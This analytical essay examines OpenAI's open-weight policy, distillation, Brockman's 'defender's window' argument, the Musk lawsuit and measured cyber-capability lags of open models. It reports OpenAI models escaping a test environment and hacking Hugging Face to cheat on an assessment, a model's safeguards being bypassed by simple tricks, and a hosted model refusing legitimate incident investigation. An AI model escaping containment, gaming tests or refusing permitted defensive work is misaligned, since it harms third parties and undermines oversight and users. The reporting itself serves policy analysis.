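Another objection was that OpenAI had given away little of value. It had compared gpt-oss only with its own models and declined to compare it with DeepSeek's models or with Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Evans wrote in *10 August* that gpt-oss did "nothing very different" and placed it in the top ten or so on most benchmarks. OpenAI launched a stronger closed model, GPT-5, in the same week as gpt-oss. By the following July the Chinese lab Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

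But gpt-oss remained popular. According to Tunguz's *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, a year after its release it had 36% as much traffic as Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Tunguz attributed this to some buyers caring most about accuracy and others about cost or speed. The critics were right that better models soon appeared, but a model well behind the frontier can still be good enough for a lot of work. That also supports the claim that open and paid models can sell side by side.

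When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it did not commit to a regular schedule of open-weight releases. This is a drawback for customers who rely on gpt-oss. A company that builds on the API can expect newer models from OpenAI, but one that needs to keep its data in-house may have to turn to another developer.

### Distillation and price

In 2026 interviewers mostly asked Brockman about other developers' open models. One concern was distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Keeping weights secret does not fully prevent this, because developers of closed models sell the outputs to the public.

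In an interview on 23 April, Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud”* (2026), the host told Brockman that open-source developers distilled each expensive new model and stayed only a couple of months behind, and asked how OpenAI could defend its investment. Brockman answered that distillation did not produce a smaller model with exactly the same ability. "If that were the case, we would just do that," he said, because the smaller model would be easier to run. He said OpenAI was really investing in "the machine that makes the machine", meaning the people, computers and ways of working that let it produce one model after another.

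This rebuts a stronger claim than the host had made. A competitor does not need a perfect copy if it can offer something almost as good for much less. Ivers recorded in *Two Interviews with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Brockman had said in June 2025 that "distillation works so well", while explaining why developers might combine many models with different strengths and costs. The two remarks are compatible, but the earlier one suggests that distilled models can be very useful even if they do not equal the original.

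When the host pressed him on price, Brockman said that OpenAI had cut the price of a given level of intelligence by at least a factor of ten each year, and that customers gained a lot from even a small improvement in ability. If both are true, OpenAI can let older abilities become cheap or even free and earn its money from the newest ones, as long as it stays ahead of its competitors. This fits the release of gpt-oss well.

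By July distillation had become a political issue. The White House accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been urging the government to treat distillation as a threat to national security. At a briefing for journalists in New York on 23 July, Brockman said it was reasonable for the public to care about national competitiveness, but that "ultimately, there is a technical question" in solving distillation, Semafor reported.

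OpenAI's technical defence against distillation is to look for suspicious customers, such as those who generate huge amounts of artificial training data or try to extract a model's reasoning. This works only for closed models, whose use OpenAI can monitor. Distillation is therefore another reason for OpenAI to keep its best weights closed, though it concerns competitors more than criminals.

When journalists at the same briefing asked Brockman about the proposed ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing" and that a ban might distract from more pressing questions about safety, but he did not say whether he opposed it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). "For any model, it's not really about who creates it," he said. He thought it mattered more how people evaluated a model, its safety and its uses.

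That is hard to reconcile with what Altman and OpenAI had said a year earlier, when they gave a model's country of origin as a main reason to want gpt-oss. A government could judge every model by the same safety tests and still prefer a domestic supplier, but Brockman did not make that argument in New York. His position on this point was closer to his 2025 argument that open models were useful whoever made them than to OpenAI's position.

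He was firmer about cost, saying "It's not the case that open source models are magically cheap" because "everything's running on the same hardware". He is right that open models still cost money to run, since a company that downloads a large one has to buy or rent the chips. OpenAI may also use its chips more efficiently. Brockman described OpenAI's chips and data centres as its advantage and said the company aimed to have the cheapest model for any task.

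But hardware is only part of the price. In April, Brockman had described OpenAI's business as obtaining computing power and reselling it at a profit. Companies that run another developer's open-weight model have no training costs to recover, and some tasks need only a small model. OpenAI itself had advertised gpt-oss as offering strong performance "at low cost" and helping organisations with small budgets.

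### The defender's window

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models, whose abilities the company had underestimated, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data for cheating on an assessment. In August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window*, an essay on his website, that the incident gave a glimpse of what ordinary attackers would be able to do within months.

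His plan for dealing with this relied on defenders using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar capabilities. Earlier that year, he wrote, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities "only to trusted defenders". But other companies had since released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities were "only a few months behind the frontier", and he expected another such release at the end of August. The window in his title is roughly the time between OpenAI's models gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up.

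Despite the word "only", the restriction was partial. Brockman described asking ChatGPT, using a publicly available model, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. In April he had explained that OpenAI put safeguards on the public version of a model while giving approved defenders more freedom. OpenAI thus tries to let the public do routine security work while reserving riskier work for people it has vetted, a division nobody can enforce once the weights are public.

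A few months help only if defenders use them, and small organisations may be slow to install repairs. Brockman urged companies to start at once, with their most exposed systems first, and to have AI check new code before it went into use. He recommended several OpenAI products but said competitors offered alternatives. He did not ask other developers to stop releasing weights.

He explained why in the Stratechery interview published on September 4th. He thought it "very important" that such capability was not "locked up forever in a small number of labs", because OpenAI's mission included a broad distribution of power. The labs could instead create "a separation in time", in which defenders got the capability first. He also warned against restricting access too tightly. When models with strong cyber abilities appeared, he said, the instinct had been to put "a bear hug" around them, and defenders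 had lost time as a result. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked why OpenAI had not used that window to secure itself before the Hugging Face incident. Brockman replied that OpenAI had begun preparing early in the year and that older models would have achieved much less, but he conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time".

These remarks are consistent with the release of gpt-oss. Under both policies, OpenAI releases abilities it considers safe enough and tries to delay the spread of more dangerous ones. The delay also protects its income, since it sells the newest abilities while they are scarce. Brockman made a similar case in 2019 for holding back GPT-2, because he wanted developers to have time to prepare.

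The staged release of GPT-2, however, ended with OpenAI publishing the full weights. Brockman has not said that OpenAI will do the same for the models behind the defender's window once defenders have had their turn. He welcomed the spread of those models' abilities and considers it important. Without a release from OpenAI, that spread depends largely on other developers, including the one whose August release he expected to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

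The two tests OpenAI applied to gpt-oss could also now conflict. A new model with strong cyber abilities might exceed the fixed risk threshold, which would be a reason to keep its weights closed. But if other companies' open-weight models could already do nearly as much, releasing the weights would add little danger. In 2025 gpt-oss passed both tests, so OpenAI did not have to decide which mattered more.

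## Safety or competition: the disputed points and the evidence

Keeping a strong model closed gives defenders time and gives OpenAI something to sell, so the reason can't be inferred from the decision alone. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman produced testimony and made private emails public about those reasons. People also dispute whether withholding weights makes anyone safer, which government testers have tried to measure, and whether access to a closed model spreads power as openness was meant to. The best evidence on the second question comes from companies that chose open weights.

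### Why OpenAI closed its models

In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he argued that the founders had agreed to develop AGI as open source, and that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons, not for safety.

OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March in a post that Brockman signed with Altman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba. They wrote that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". To support this, they quoted an email that Sutskever sent to Musk, Altman and Brockman on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch.

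Responding to the Slate Star Codex article about a hard takeoff, Sutskever accepted its warning that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person build unsafe AI. He concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" if everyone benefited from the results. Musk answered "Yup".

The email is good evidence that safety was a reason for secrecy before OpenAI had anything to sell. Sutskever wrote it, but it fits what Brockman wrote on Reddit that month, when he called openness a tactic. The main text of the 2024 post ends its quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI also released the full email, and CMSWire concluded that the company's openness had been mostly a recruiting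 tactic. One clause by one founder is too little evidence for that conclusion. Brockman told the Senate later in 2016 that publishing attracted top scientists, but he gave other reasons for it too.

OpenAI's launch publicity makes the email more awkward for the company. Altman had told the public that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but within a month the founders were privately discussing when to stop sharing. OpenAI published that discussion eight years later, when it helped the company's defence.

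The clearest evidence for competition comes from Brockman's own testimony on 5 May 2026 about OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that he said DeepMind had a comparable project built around another game but so far "had nothing", and that this contributed to the decision not to open-source the technology. Only "had nothing" is a direct quotation. The rest is a reporter's paraphrase, and "contributed" leaves room for other reasons. The natural reading is that OpenAI had a lead and did not want to give it away. Fear of misuse can hardly explain the decision, because a program that plays a video game is close to harmless.

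It is also hard to reconcile with the early mission page, where OpenAI had said it would not keep information private for private benefit. One defence, which the founders seem to have believed, is that a lead over DeepMind was a public benefit. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman testified that the non-profit mission gave OpenAI "moral high ground" over competitors like DeepMind, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Anyone who believes that would see hiding a result from DeepMind as a safety measure. But this defence turns every commercial advantage into a safety benefit, and nobody outside the company has a reason to accept it without independent evidence that OpenAI would handle AGI better.

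Competition could also be a reason to open a model. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before the open-model company Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison 2026, quoting trial evidence). The first aim could conceivably be about safety, but the second is plainly about rivals. The email gives Altman's view, and no reply from Brockman is known. OpenAI published no such model until gpt-oss, almost three years later.

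The email weakens the misuse argument for keeping GPT-3 closed, at least by 2022. Two years after OpenAI had said it could not respond to misuse of an open model, its chief executive was ready to release one about as capable as GPT-3.

OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's record on openness. When one of them asked him about the "Yup" email and whether his company xAI had open-sourced its advanced Grok models, Musk replied, "No, but it will", according to The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His answer damages his credibility as an advocate of openness, but it isn't evidence of why OpenAI closed its models.

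The court did not decide the question either. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The deadline barred his main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors did not consider the merits, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's use of his $38 million in donations and its turn to profit, not whether closing weights was a sound safety policy.

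The most informative cases are those in which safety and competition would have led to different decisions. GPT-2 is evidence for the safety explanation, because OpenAI had no product to protect in 2019 and released the full weights once it had found little misuse. Dota 2 is evidence for the competition explanation. o3 probably is too, because OpenAI kept it closed although it was below the "High" risk threshold, which OpenAI also used to clear gpt-oss for release. (OpenAI has not published a test of o3 tuned for harm, so the comparison is not exact.) Both reasons favoured keeping GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed. To tell how much each reason mattered, outsiders would need the internal record of those decisions, and above all any evidence of what OpenAI would have done with a model that was valuable and clearly safe.

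### How much time closed weights buy

Whatever OpenAI's motive, withholding weights might still protect people. The usual objection is that other developers soon publish something as good. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how soon for hacking skills in July 2026, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

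The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked for the older closed models that performed about as well. It used two kinds of test:

- 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest call for ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.
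- Simulated networks that a model must break into without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to conquer, which would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. Each model's score was its average progress over ten runs.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills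 similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The network results are weaker evidence than the short-task results, because UK AISI has fewer networks to test on. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean success against a well-guarded company. But the institute did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Later measurements vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a similar index to find, for each open model, the first public closed model that had matched it.

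| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 175 days at release |

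The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows until a better open model appears, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro has two figures. It is not clear that the general lag is shrinking, since by Raschka's method Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

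General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. The earlier Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, but Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on cyber tasks in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

A head start of a few months can help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their tests, simple tricks bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with its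 developer, Z.ai, but US government testers also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The defenders therefore had a head start, though some of the vulnerabilities they found may still have been unrepaired when it ended.

The delay is much less helpful to people who are slow to update, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Finding flaws earlier does not solve that problem, because users would still need to receive the fixes sooner.

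Defenders also have to start again with each new generation of models. On 1 December UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network is better secured than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in (UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). If open models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skill in the first half of 2027. The wait could be longer, because UK AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

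None of these studies measured how much of the lag OpenAI caused. A company that is clearly ahead creates the whole delay by withholding its weights, but when several companies have similar models, the delay lasts only until one of them releases its weights. Z.ai ended the delay when it published GLM-5.3, very probably the release that Brockman had expected at the end of August. Even Z.ai waited two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This resembled, on a smaller scale, the staged release OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

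Actual attacks are a better measure of safety than test scores, but few are well documented. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited public reports that a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn had used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack came from OpenAI's own models, whose weights were secret. Closed weights prevent outsiders from altering a model, but they did not keep these models inside their test environment. To determine how much the delay improves safety, investigators would have to record which models attackers used, and software makers would have to record how many flaws they repaired before open models could find them.

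### Reach and control

OpenAI answers the charge that it concentrates power by pointing to how many people it serves. In the March 2024 post, Brockman and his co-authors wrote that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of ChatGPT every day. Their examples included cheaper advice for farmers in Kenya and India. This is a serious argument, because few people could run a leading model themselves even if they had the weights.

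But the founders had also worried about who controls AI, and a ChatGPT user controls very little. Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July 2026 break-in, when it wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. As it explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the work because an investigator's request full of real attack commands looks the same as an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data on its own systems.

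Fortune (2026) reported that the model which refused was American but unnamed, so it may not have been OpenAI's. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised having a capable model tested and ready before an emergency. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway, and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

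Forlini reported that Brockman did not answer directly when journalists asked whether it was concerning that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model. He said that "putting these tools in defenders' hands is very important", which is the purpose of OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders. The programme helps companies that OpenAI has already approved. A company that has not applied before it discovers a break-in over a weekend cannot count on it, and approval does not help an organisation that must keep the evidence on its own machines. The security training company SANS likewise argues that a fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

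Ordinary businesses have been choosing open weights too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company had paid the developers.

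The chairmen consider American companies' use of Chinese models a danger and want to bar those models from federal contract work. Their explanation for this use is awkward for OpenAI, which had released gpt-oss a year earlier to encourage the world to build on American models. They say companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and they found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative.

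UK AISI's figures support the companies on price. In each of two comparisons, it looked at tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 in one, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28 in the other. These figures use advertised prices, and the cost of running the open models may differ. The closed models are also Anthropic's, not OpenAI's. Brockman was right that open models are not "magically cheap", but a customer would have had a good reason to switch to them at these prices.

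Customers who use a model through a company can also lose access without their consent. According to Forlini, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns. Nobody can withdraw a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, which protects Airbnb but also makes open weights dangerous.

Companies that use open weights still depend partly on the model's developer. Airbnb can keep its current version of Qwen forever, but it relies on Alibaba for a better one. The House investigators noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, gives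 these companies an American option, though Raschka places it about three months behind the best Chinese model.

The dispute is partly about what the founders meant by distributing AI. ChatGPT has done more than any set of published weights if they meant letting as many people as possible use it, but Z.ai and Alibaba have recently done more than OpenAI if they meant that no single company should decide what others may do with it. The factual part of the dispute is how often closed models refuse legitimate work. OpenAI could help answer this by publishing how many defenders apply for trusted access, how many it approves and how long they wait.
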